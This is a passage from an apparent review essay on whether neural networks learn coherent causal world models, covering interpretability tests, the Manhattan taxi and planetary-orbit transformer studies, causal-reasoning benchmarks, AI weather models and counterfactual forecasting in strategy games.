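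Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. For example, researchers may find a set of components that affects a behaviour and then call it "the" circuit for that behaviour. Joshi and colleagues call this a pilot study, and they blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable experiments.

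Counterfactual claims are easier to test in a network than in a patient, because researchers can run the same input twice and change one activation the second time. But they still have to decide what else to hold fixed. For instance, if later attention heads compensate for one that is removed, the result depends on whether researchers hold those later heads fixed.

### Testing a mechanism on unfamiliar cases

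If a mechanism explains a model's correct answers, checking whether the mechanism is working should help predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly. Huang and colleagues tested this with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on five tasks. They changed the prompts in ten ways that made the model less accurate without changing the task, such as adding typos or using a different currency.

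Their best method uses interchange interventions. In the task with Juana and Kristi, one variable records whether the answer is the first or second name mentioned. The researchers copy this variable's value from a new sentence into sentences the model already completes correctly. If the model then gives the name in the matching position, they predict that its answer to the new sentence is correct.

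They compared this method with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the last token of the prompt. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Interchange interventions | Model's confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient, with names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Say whether a price is in a given range, with a different currency format | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |

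Interchange interventions gave the best predictions for eight of the ten changes. They did worse than the model's confidence on a longer version of an instruction-following task (0.860 against 0.931). They also had no advantage on familiar multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where the researchers knew little about how the model finds its answers.

These results are good evidence that interventions can reveal something that remains useful beyond the original test cases. But the method requires researchers to know the right causal variables in advance, and the changes to the prompts left those variables in place, while a new kind of election or financial crisis might alter them. Huang and colleagues also found that some variables in early layers strongly affected the output but were poor predictors of success, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers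 correctly.

### What each account predicts

Researchers can tell a causal model from heuristics only in cases where the two give different answers. In Sasaki and colleagues' study of length comparisons, for example, the correct rule explained 69% of the variation in one model's preferences across all questions, while two crude cues explained 82%. The gap was much larger when the lengths were nearly equal, where the cues often conflicted.

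The table shows what each method should find in such cases if the candidate models are right and the researchers look in the right places.

| Method | The prediction uses a causal model | The prediction uses heuristics | The prediction uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective probe | Reads the causal model's variables | Reads the cues, and perhaps the causal variables too | Reads the causal variables and the cues |
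| Ablation | Removing a variable harms predictions that depend on it, whatever the surface details | Removing a cue mainly harms cases that contain it | Removing one mechanism does limited harm, or harms only some cases |
| Activation patching | Changing a variable moves the prediction, even if the cues stay the same | Changing a cue moves the prediction, even if the causal variables stay the same | Both changes matter, together or on different inputs |
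| Interchange interventions | The causal candidate predicts the new outputs | A cue-based candidate predicts them better | A combined candidate does best and correctly says which mechanism new inputs will use |

Unlike probes, interchange interventions can separate the three accounts, but only if researchers have written down a good candidate for each. If they test only a causal candidate and it fails, they have learned little about heuristics.

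A search for a causal model can fail even when the network uses one. The researchers may have chosen the wrong variables, as when linear probes looked for black and white pieces in Othello-GPT although the network represented "mine" and "yours". They may have looked in the wrong layer, or missed a second pathway that does the same job. Their map may be too weak. In one test by Sutter and colleagues, even the non-linear map matched a candidate only about half the time. Further experiments suggested that the network contained the information the candidate needed, but that the map was not powerful enough to use it. To show that a network uses heuristics, researchers have to find the cues and show that they control the prediction.

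A series of interventions could show whether a network uses a causal model to make a particular prediction. For example, a network might give a 72% chance of a storm when the barometer reads low. If it uses the causal model of pressure, needle and storm, it should estimate an 89% chance that the pressure is low and base its forecast on that estimate.

Researchers could replace this estimate with the estimate from a day when the needle reads high, about 2%, and leave the rest of the input unchanged. If the network relies on the estimate, its forecast should fall to 12%. If it relies instead on a direct link from low readings to storms, the forecast should stay at 72%. If it combines the two, the forecast might fall between those values.

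The researchers would also need to test an input that says somebody is holding the needle down. The estimated chance of low pressure should be 30%, and the forecast 31%. Replacing that 30% with the 89% estimate from an ordinary day with a low reading should bring the forecast back to 72%. This would show that the forecast fell because the network had stopped inferring the pressure from the needle. A network that passes the first test but still forecasts 72% when told the needle is being held down isn't using the right causal model.

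The same swaps should work on days the researchers didn't use to find the pressure estimate, and should fail in a network with random weights. Together, these results would be strong evidence that the network used the causal model for that forecast, though it might still use a shortcut for others.

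## What errors on unfamiliar cases show

A network that predicts well on familiar cases and badly on unfamiliar ones may have no coherent model of the situation and have succeeded by using local cues. Or it may have a coherent model that it fails to use properly under the new conditions. Researchers may not be able to tell which, just as a passenger may not be able to tell whether a driver took a wrong turning because her map is inaccurate or because she lost track of where she was.

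The most thoroughly studied example is a network that gives taxi directions in Manhattan. Two teams have analysed it and reached opposite conclusions about its map.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They wrote each taxi ride as a sequence of tokens for the start, the destination, the compass direction of each move (such as N, NW or E) and the stop. They then trained transformers to predict the next token, without showing them a map.

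One model trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks. All three gave good directions between new pairs of places. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, meaning that a street left the intersection in that direction.

A model's legal turns can be weak evidence that it has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Any column that isn't full is a legal move, so a program that picks columns at random will choose a legal one in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

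They therefore designed a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. Going north then east may lead to the same corner as going east then north, and the streets ahead don't depend on which way the taxi came. If $q(s)$ is the state after route $s$, and $L(s)$ is the set of continuations the model accepts after $s$, a model with a coherent map should satisfy

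$$q(s_1) = q(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; L(s_1) = L(s_2)$$

In this same-state test, the researchers sample continuations after one route and check whether the model gives every token in them a probability above 1% after the other route. The model's score is the share of route pairs that pass this check.

The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with random legal ones, then checked whether the model still completed a valid route.

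| Training routes | Same-state score | Valid routes, no detours | 10% of turns replaced | 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

A harsher version replaced 75% of turns with the legal turn the model gave the lowest probability. The random-walk model then completed only 51% of its routes.

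Finally, the researchers drew the map implied by each model's directions. Their algorithm started with the real intersections and added a false street only when no real one could explain a direction. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers randomly changed directions in correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model was very far from recovering Manhattan's streets.

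Vafa and colleagues drew this map from the model's outputs, though *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, later described it as the result of analysing the model's internal state. Vafa and colleagues also used a linear probe on the activations, and it identified the random-walk model's current intersection 99% of the time.

### The map inside the random-walk model

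Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations in much more detail. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave each intersection its own direction in the activations. To find where the model represented the taxi on a new ride, they checked which intersection's average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method identified the correct intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

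To test whether the model uses this position, the researchers edited it. Suppose the taxi is just south of its goal, so it should go north. The researchers subtract the direction for that intersection and add the one for an intersection just west of the goal. If the model relies on its represented position, it should now choose east. In 200 such tests, the model chose the move that suited the new position 93% of the time. It did so 8% of the time when the researchers used random intersections, and never without an edit.

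To test for streets, the researchers inserted an intersection's direction, gave the model a move and checked which other intersection's direction grew most. Out of 4,516 candidates, the correct next intersection came first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%. Linear probes were also 89% accurate at identifying where a move would lead, even from intersections they had not been trained on.

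A separate signal, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing, the model travelled that way over the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, the model's success at reaching goals 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of its moves were still legal, so the model can follow the streets without this signal.

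### How a good map leads to illegal turns

The model stores its intersections in superposition. Most of the variation among the 4,516 directions fits into 244 of the network's 1,600 dimensions, so a strong signal for one intersection also partly activates others.

Suppose the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 500, and the direction for a wrong intersection overlaps with the true one's by 0.6. The wrong intersection then gets a signal of 300, and noise would have to raise it by more than 200 relative to the true signal to make it stronger. If the true signal drops to 200, the wrong signal is 120, and a relative increase of just over 80 is enough. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the true one.

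Most of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. If the model confuses two intersections that both have exits north and east, its next turn will still be legal. It can then recover the taxi's position from the activations for the preceding moves, which also record where the taxi was.

The true signal becomes much weaker when a ride is already long and the goal is still far away. This rarely happens in training, where rides typically start 9 moves from the goal. In the rides Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map, the typical starting distance was 32 moves. When Beckmann and colleagues generated similar rides, positions at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 from the goal made up 5.4% of all positions, compared with 0.1% on ordinary rides. These positions accounted for 57% of the rides that ended in an illegal move.

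In this stress test, the model made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides, although the taxi's true position could be decoded with 99% accuracy. These figures are compatible because the first is measured per ride and the second per position. If each move had a 0.15% chance of being illegal, a 60-move ride would have about an 8.6% chance of including at least one illegal move (1 − 0.9985⁶⁰).

The 99% is also an average, and decoding was much worse just before the errors. For slightly more than half of the illegal moves, a wrong intersection had the strongest signal. For another 24%, the true intersection had the strongest signal, but others influenced the choice. Beckmann and colleagues then removed the noise from the part of the activations that stores position, while keeping the true signal. This cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

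They also reinforced the correct position after every move. The share of stress-test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on the harsher detours rose from 63% to 72%. The same-state score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the same-state test and could read the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed. Those failures had seemed to be the most direct evidence that the model confused its location, but they came later, in the continuations. With the same routes but more distant destinations, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

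The scoring rule makes long continuations especially difficult. The researchers sample 30 continuations for each pair, and the pair fails if any of them contains even one unlikely token. If each continuation has 80 tokens and each token has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, only about 9% of pairs would pass. Rare errors can therefore produce a low score even if the model correctly represents the endpoint of the two routes.

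For this model, then, it was a mistake to infer a bad map from bad directions. The earlier check showed that evenly scattered random errors would not produce such a tangled map, but the model's errors were concentrated on long, difficult rides. However, the evidence for the street connections is weaker than for the intersections. Even with the position reinforced, 28% of the detour rides failed, so Beckmann and colleagues haven't fully repaired the model's navigation.

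### Similar successes without a good map

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to the two models trained on shortest routes. They could reliably read only 13% and 17% of the intersections in these models, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk model. Editing the represented position worked in most cases for only 15% and 17% of intersections, compared with 94% in the random-walk model. Both shortest-route models had a working goal compass, but their maps were poor, as Vafa and colleagues had concluded.

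Only one of the three models with nearly perfect legal-turn scores had a good map. The detour and same-state tests ranked the random-walk model well above the other two, so failures on unfamiliar cases are useful evidence. But it was a mistake to treat a low score as a direct measure of the map's accuracy.

Changing what a network learns to predict can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network on the Manhattan rides to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. The network got a same-state score of 0.71. Beckmann and colleagues compared a small network of this kind with an ordinary one of the same size. The same-state score was only slightly higher for the first network (0.56 against 0.52), but their probes identified where streets led 95% of the time in that network and 82% of the time in the ordinary one.

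These results don't show whether a different model has a coherent representation of a different problem. Vafa and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on puzzles about where three people are sitting. It solved every puzzle whose clues determined the whole arrangement, but its same-state score was 0.21. Its failures might come from poor representations or from trouble using good ones, and the taxi results can't show which.

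### Planetary orbits and the force of gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned the law of gravity. A transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences of positions predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999).

They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

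$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that already used forces to predict orbits should learn this task easily. But after training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the forces poorly.

The researchers also trained the network on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the right law every time.

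This comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the positions give little information about $m_1$, which the comparison model received directly. The transformer could also predict orbits without using forces. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them, and an ellipse fitted to past positions can predict later ones.

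*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) also reports a problem with how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The network had to learn which intervals were close together, but did so only roughly. A circular orbit appeared in its representation as four blurred clouds, which would make it hard to compute distances, let alone forces.

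Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as continuous numbers and added some noise during training to make the networks less sensitive to small errors. A network that could use 100 past positions represented the properties of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). A network that could use only the last two positions represented the force better than the ellipse, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the force.

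Two positions are enough to predict the next one if the network can compute the force. Over a short time $\Delta t$,

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the planet's position and $\mathbf{a}$ is its acceleration, which equals the force divided by its mass. Suppose a planet has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in 0.2 units of time. At the same speed in a straight line, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). If gravity accelerates it by 1 unit towards the sun at (0, 0), this subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate and gives (0.980, 0.199), which is on a circular orbit.

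The network given more past positions made better long-range predictions, so accuracy on ordinary orbits doesn't favour the force-based method. If something knocked the planet off course, an ellipse fitted to its earlier path would be wrong, but the force would still depend only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues therefore suspect that a force-based network would predict unfamiliar cases better, though they call this speculation. Their evidence that a network represents forces comes from linear probes, which don't establish that its predictions use those forces.

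The original orbit network probably lacked a model of forces. But it may have had a geometric model of orbits, so its failure to apply Newton's law doesn't mean it had no coherent model.

### Knowing the layout but failing to use it

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) studied language models that seem to represent a layout without being able to use it. They used the task where a model reads a list of words from a random walk on a hidden grid. They call a representation *inert* if the model has it but doesn't use it in its response.

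Four openly available models formed representations that reflected the grid. They usually gave a valid next word when they continued the list. They did much worse when the list was in the user's message and they had to reply with the next word, although their activations reflected the grid equally well.

In a second test, the models saw example pairs that linked each word to the one two steps below it, then had to apply the rule to a new word. They got about 40% right on a 4×4 grid. Given every word's coordinates, some models got more than 75% right. The models could therefore learn the rule from examples, but they had trouble applying it to a grid they had to infer. The activations for words in the example pairs also reflected the grid less well than those for the same words in the walk, so part of the problem may be that information about the grid didn't carry over to the pairs.

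Lepori and colleagues also tested leading reasoning models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did better when the words were arranged in a line, but very poorly on grids. The two Gemini models they examined further scored near-perfectly when given the coordinates, so they too could follow the rule.

These results suggest that the representations had no effect on the answers, but a stronger test would be to change the representations and see whether the answers change. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues ran this test on three Qwen3 models in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), using fruit names as the words. Before the question, they added up to 32 worked examples, each with the fruits in a different arrangement. The examples did not show where the fruits were in the question itself.

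The models became more accurate on all five layouts tested when the prompt included worked examples, but probes could read which fruits were neighbours about equally well with or without the examples. The researchers then tested how much more damage it did to remove the layout information from the activations than to remove random information of the same dimension. The difference was greater when the prompt included the examples. This is good evidence that the models had already represented the layout and that the examples led them to use it more.

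The examples also moved the layout information into directions in the activations nearly perpendicular to those used without examples. Probes trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them, so a researcher who used only those probes might wrongly conclude that the second set of activations lacked the layout. Matsutani and colleagues caution that their comparison rules out general damage from removing information, but not damage to other representations the task needs.

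### Telling a missing model from a misused one

It is most useful to probe a network when it makes an error, because a probe that is right 99% of the time may be wrong in exactly those cases. If the probe still decodes the correct state, the problem probably lies in how the network uses that state. If it doesn't, researchers need to check whether the network represents the same state correctly in easier cases. The taxi model does, so its map is intact even when it misrepresents its position.

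The pattern of errors can also help distinguish a false map from a failure to track the taxi's position. If the model's map has a false street at an intersection, the model should make the same mistake whenever a taxi reaches it. If the model turns correctly there on short rides and makes mistakes only on long ones, a tracking failure is more likely.

Researchers can also try to repair the failure, but a repair can supply the information the model had lost, as reinforcing the taxi's true position does. The improvement shows that the model can use a correct position, but researchers must already know that position to make the repair. Worked examples from other arrangements are a cleaner test because the model still has to work out the current arrangement itself.

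Suppose a network forecasts storms well at sea level but predicts them constantly for a mountain town, where the thin air keeps the barometer low. Researchers could first check whether the network's activations represent the town's altitude. If so, they could add examples from other mountains to the prompt. Better forecasts would suggest that the network had represented the altitude without using it, but the examples might also have taught it a new shortcut, such as ignoring the barometer in any mountain town. To check, they could change the represented altitude to sea level but not the barometer reading. If the network now uses altitude to interpret the reading, the chance of a storm it predicts should rise again.

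## Whether AI systems can predict the effects of a change

A network that represents a town's altitude and uses it to interpret the barometer could still be wrong about what happens when someone forces the needle down. To predict this correctly, it must have learned what causes what, which usually can't be determined from records of what happened.

Countries that eat more chocolate also win more Nobel prizes per head. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) turns this correlation into a small model in which half of all countries are rich. A rich country has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a 50% chance of winning many prizes. A poor country does neither. In a rival model, wealth plays no part, and eating a lot of chocolate raises the chance of winning many prizes from one in six to one in two.

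| | Wealth causes both | Chocolate causes prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of countries that eat a lot of chocolate | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of many prizes in a country that eats a lot | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of many prizes in a country that doesn't | 17% | 17% |
| Chance of many prizes if a government makes its people eat a lot | 25% | 50% |

These models agree on the first three rows and disagree only about the effect of a chocolate policy, so counting cannot show which is correct. The same was true of the two graphs that fitted the barometer records equally well. Zečević and colleagues cite a general theorem that, without causal assumptions, observational data cannot uniquely determine the answers to questions about interventions.

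The assumptions can be modest. If the records also listed each country's wealth, and we assumed that chocolate doesn't make countries rich and that nothing besides wealth affects both chocolate and prizes, we could compare rich countries with each other and find that chocolate makes no difference. But the assumptions can't come from the counts themselves.

### Causal facts in text

A language model trains on sentences rather than bare counts, and a sentence such as "rich countries can afford both more chocolate and more research" favours the first column of the table. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole in the theorem. One could learn that altitude lowers temperature by analysing measurements from many mountains or by reading the encyclopedia article, and a language model learns it from text like the article.

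"Causal Parrots" conjectures that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the causal fact appeared in its training text and training rewarded repeating it. Such a model, which the paper calls a "causal parrot", would learn false causal claims as readily as true ones.

Zečević and colleagues tested models from 2023 and earlier, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", Meta's OPT got 20% right, GPT-3 45% and a German model, Luminous, 50%. GPT-4 got them all right, though the researchers warn that it may have seen the questions in training. It also correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, without worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4 can hardly have known in advance what a Blaong causes, so it must at least have applied a general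 pattern for linking causes. It missed two of nine similar questions about real things. It got those two right when the prompt included worked examples, but the researchers point out that a model shown such examples may be copying the steps.

The conjecture is hard to test, because confirming it requires finding the relevant facts in the training data, which Zečević and colleagues consider close to infeasible. The source of a causal fact also matters less than it seems. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer read it or heard it from somebody. Zečević and colleagues accept that a system can count as causal for a particular question if it has the right fact, whatever the source. A causal reasoner, unlike a parrot, can work out the effect of a change that nobody has described.

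There are two reasons to think that a system trained on text could predict the effects of a change. First, text describes interventions as well as observations. Drug trials, recipes and bug reports all describe what somebody changed and what happened next.

Second, a learner can pick up a method as well as facts. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues consider a learner that trains only by studying the behaviour of others. If those others first experiment and then act on the results, the learner can acquire the habit of experimenting and later apply it to a new system. Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations in language help the learner do this. They claim only that such passive learning is possible in principle in more realistic environments, and they expect systems that also train by acting to learn more robust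 causal strategies.

An opinion article in Communications of the ACM, *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, takes the opposite view. It argues that prediction from past data is always backward-looking, whereas people can form a theory that the data seem to contradict and then run an experiment to test it, a step it says nobody can automate. Part of its evidence, the failure of AI systems on the ARC puzzles, is out of date, because the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. The claim about experiments needs to be tested separately.

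### High scores without the causal graph

For three years the usual test of formal causal reasoning was CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023. A program generates its questions, which cover all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a causal graph in words, gives some probabilities and asks for a yes or no answer. The first models tested did slightly better than guessing. Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) and found that current reasoning models regularly score above 90%.

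Clarke and colleagues then deleted parts of the questions. Without the background and the description of the graph, a question no longer has a unique answer, yet the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities that the calculation requires, accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance.

A shortcut explains much of this. Many of the questions are about whether doing one thing makes another more likely, and the first two numbers are the chances of the second thing without and with the first. Comparing those numbers gives the right answer almost every time. The same comparison would fail for the barometer, because storms are much more common when the reading is low, but forcing the needle doesn't affect the weather. CLadder evidently produces few questions of this type in which the comparison gives a different answer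 from the causal effect. A random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, reached 87% using only surface features of the text.

Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the leading models were trained on copies of CLadder and learned its patterns. Their evidence for brittleness is strong. On one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about 0% across 100 attempts.

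The deletions are weaker evidence about reasoning. A competent statistician without the graph would probably assume there was no common cause and compare the two numbers as well. The small drop shows that the test seldom requires the graph, but a model might still use it when a question does.

CounterBench, a second test, contains similar counterfactual questions about things with abstract names. The leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than chance, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. If the leading models had relied on the same surface features as the random forest, they should have done about as well on CounterBench. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the models seem to be using something else. Near-chance scores are also hard to reconcile with a general ability to reason about counterfactuals, so a high score on CLadder is weak evidence for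 or against such an ability.

*CausalFlip* (2026) tries to prevent such shortcuts by using questions in which familiar wording is misleading. It reports that training methods that rely on semantic patterns fail on these questions, while training on the intermediate causal steps improves accuracy.

Researchers can also check for recitation by disguising a famous result. One experiment found that a job-training programme raised participants' 1978 earnings by $1,794 on average. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes giving an AI agent non-experimental data on the programme and asking it to estimate the effect. Since the agent may remember the figure, the researchers resample the data, rename the columns and shift the participants' earnings. If they add $1,794 to each participant's earnings, the true effect becomes $3,588, and an agent that still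 answers $1,794 is reciting the published figure.

All these tests supply the data and the question. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that tests like CLadder don't require a judgement about whether the available evidence supports a causal conclusion at all, though real decisions constantly do. When the evidence doesn't support one, someone has to collect better evidence.

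### Choosing which experiment to run

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can predict the effects of a change. In the main task, a production system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has begun to produce less, and the model has 15 experiments to find a repair. In each experiment, it can either record 400 units as they currently run, or set any of about 25 controls and observe a fresh batch of 400. The researchers assigned the causal role of each control at random, so knowing about real greenhouses is little help and there is no memorised answer to repeat.

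A model passes if its repair achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and its account of the causes is mostly right. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the test systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model passed in less than 4%.

Models did far better on a companion task in which the question already names the comparison to make or the decision to take. Nine of 17 models scored at least 96% on the simpler questions, and the best scored 94% on the harder ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was near the top on the harder questions, with 90%, although it almost never repaired a failing system. A model can therefore be good at answering a causal question that someone else has posed but bad at working out which question to ask.

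The two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the right direction in about 90% of the systems, but they tried a repair that worked in only about half of their investigations. In the rest, they were usually missing a second control or the right dose. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes, or more than 6% of those where a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another.

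Poor record-keeping caused some of the failures. At each turn the models received only the latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues gave Astra the full history instead, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%.

These results count against the strongest version of the parrot claim, and against the claim that nobody can automate experimentation. No text contained the answers, and the best models often found them by experiment. But finding a repair doesn't require a model of the system. A simple procedure that ranks the controls by their correlation with output, then tests them, repaired 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for Astra. Astra's explanations of the causes are better evidence of such a model, because the simple procedure can't give good ones. Astra adequately explained the causes for about four in five of its working repairs.

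### Changing the weather in an AI weather model

The physics of weather is well known, unlike the workings of Chen and colleagues' invented factories. AI weather models such as Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet learn from decades of past weather, without being given the equations of motion, to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead. They repeat this step to forecast several days.

Hakim and Masanam (2024), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran Pangu-Weather from artificial starting states unlike those in its training data. They added a single disturbance to average conditions. A disturbance on the winter jet stream over the North Pacific grew into a realistic cyclone with fronts. An area of low pressure in the subtropical Atlantic became a hurricane if it was deep enough, but not when they set the humidity to zero. Real hurricanes draw their energy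 from moist air, so the model responded correctly to the removal of moisture, even though no weather record contains such a change.

Weather records are unusually complete, so this is not a counterexample to the theorem about observational data. Seeing and doing differ because of hidden common causes, such as wealth in the chocolate example. If the records describe nearly everything that influences the next few hours, hardly any such cause remains hidden. Predicting what follows an observed state is then almost the same as predicting what would follow if somebody created that state, as long as the records include states similar enough to learn from.

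Sun and colleagues (2025) tested that last condition in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* They trained versions of FourCastNet with and without category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, the strongest, then tested them on category 5 storms. All versions were about equally accurate for global weather, but the version trained without strong cyclones from any part of the world could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately.

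Removing the strong storms from only one ocean basin did less harm. That version of the model still had some skill at forecasting the strongest storms in that basin, so it must have applied something it learned from storms elsewhere.

A meteorologist's equations apply to both strong and weak storms. FourCastNet seems to have learned relationships that hold in different places, but only up to the intensities in its training data. Pangu-Weather's hurricanes are consistent with this, because its training data included real hurricanes. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that an AI weather model can predict the effects of a change correctly within the range of its training data and fail outside it.

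### If the opposition wins the election

People who forecast political and economic events have a very incomplete record of the present, so the difference between observing an event and causing it matters much more. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being bad when a country votes. The opposition has a 70% chance of winning if the economy is bad and a 30% chance if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 60% chance of staying bad the following year, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad.

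If we learn that the opposition won, the economy was probably already bad, and the chance of a bad economy next year is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48%. If we learn that the government won, the chance is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 32%. These conditional forecasts are correct, but a voter who reads them as the effect of the election will think the opposition harms the economy. The causal forecast is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40%, whichever side wins.

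*Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes a case in which the company FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an event, caused mainly by AI, that does more than $1 billion of damage. The model gave 62% if the United States passed a legislative pause on training frontier AI before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. In its written reasoning, the model estimated the chance of such a pause at 1.5% and explained that only a severe shock could bring one about so quickly. Such a shock would make both the law and the damage likely. FutureSearch considers this a well-reasoned answer to the question, but misleading for a policymaker deciding whether to support a pause.

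FutureSearch tries to get causal forecasts by telling its forecasting system to imagine advising someone who is about to make a decision, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. It recommends the method only when one person is deciding soon, supplies the context and can't easily reverse the decision. Its evidence that the method works is its own reading of the system's reasoning, and the company hasn't fixed the example about the pause.

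The blog Astral Codex Ten, reporting on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes another way to make a causal forecast, which is to combine many conditional ones. A forecaster could consider a bad economy and a good one separately, find that the election makes no difference in either case, and average the results to get 40%. An AI system could do this for a thousand combinations of circumstances.

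However, the forecaster needs a causal model to choose which variables to hold fixed. If a war hurts both the economy and the government's chances of re-election, not holding the war fixed leaves part of the misleading correlation in place. But if the winner passes a tax cut, holding the tax cut fixed removes part of the election's real effect.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier, and the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They did not seem to fully understand conditional questions. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought current systems were still behind the best human forecasters. This second-hand account of older systems is only weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

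### Replaying a game with one change

Nobody can rerun an election with a different winner, so it is hard to check a forecast of what would have changed. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests causal forecasts in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. The researchers give a language model a report on a game at turn 60 and ask what will have happened by later turns. They can also copy the saved game, change one thing and play on, then check a forecast of the change's effects against the result.

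Lee and colleagues' first trials tested two changes, switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. On average, each of nine models made forecasts closer to the changed game's outcome when it was told about the change. But in a separate trial with Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360 when the model had to account for the new government, which is worse than always saying 50%. A meaningless condition hardly affected the score, so the wording of the question didn't cause the decline. Lee and colleagues describe these trials as demonstrations.

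Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger test in the same game, with 11 models, 475 game worlds and 11 kinds of change. They compared each model's forecast with and without a change, and did the same for the game itself. If $d_c$ is the real effect on some quantity $c$, such as a civilization's score, and $\hat{d}_c$ is the effect that the model predicts, then

$$\text{Capture} = 1 - \frac{\sum_c |\hat{d}_c - d_c|}{\sum_c |d_c|}$$

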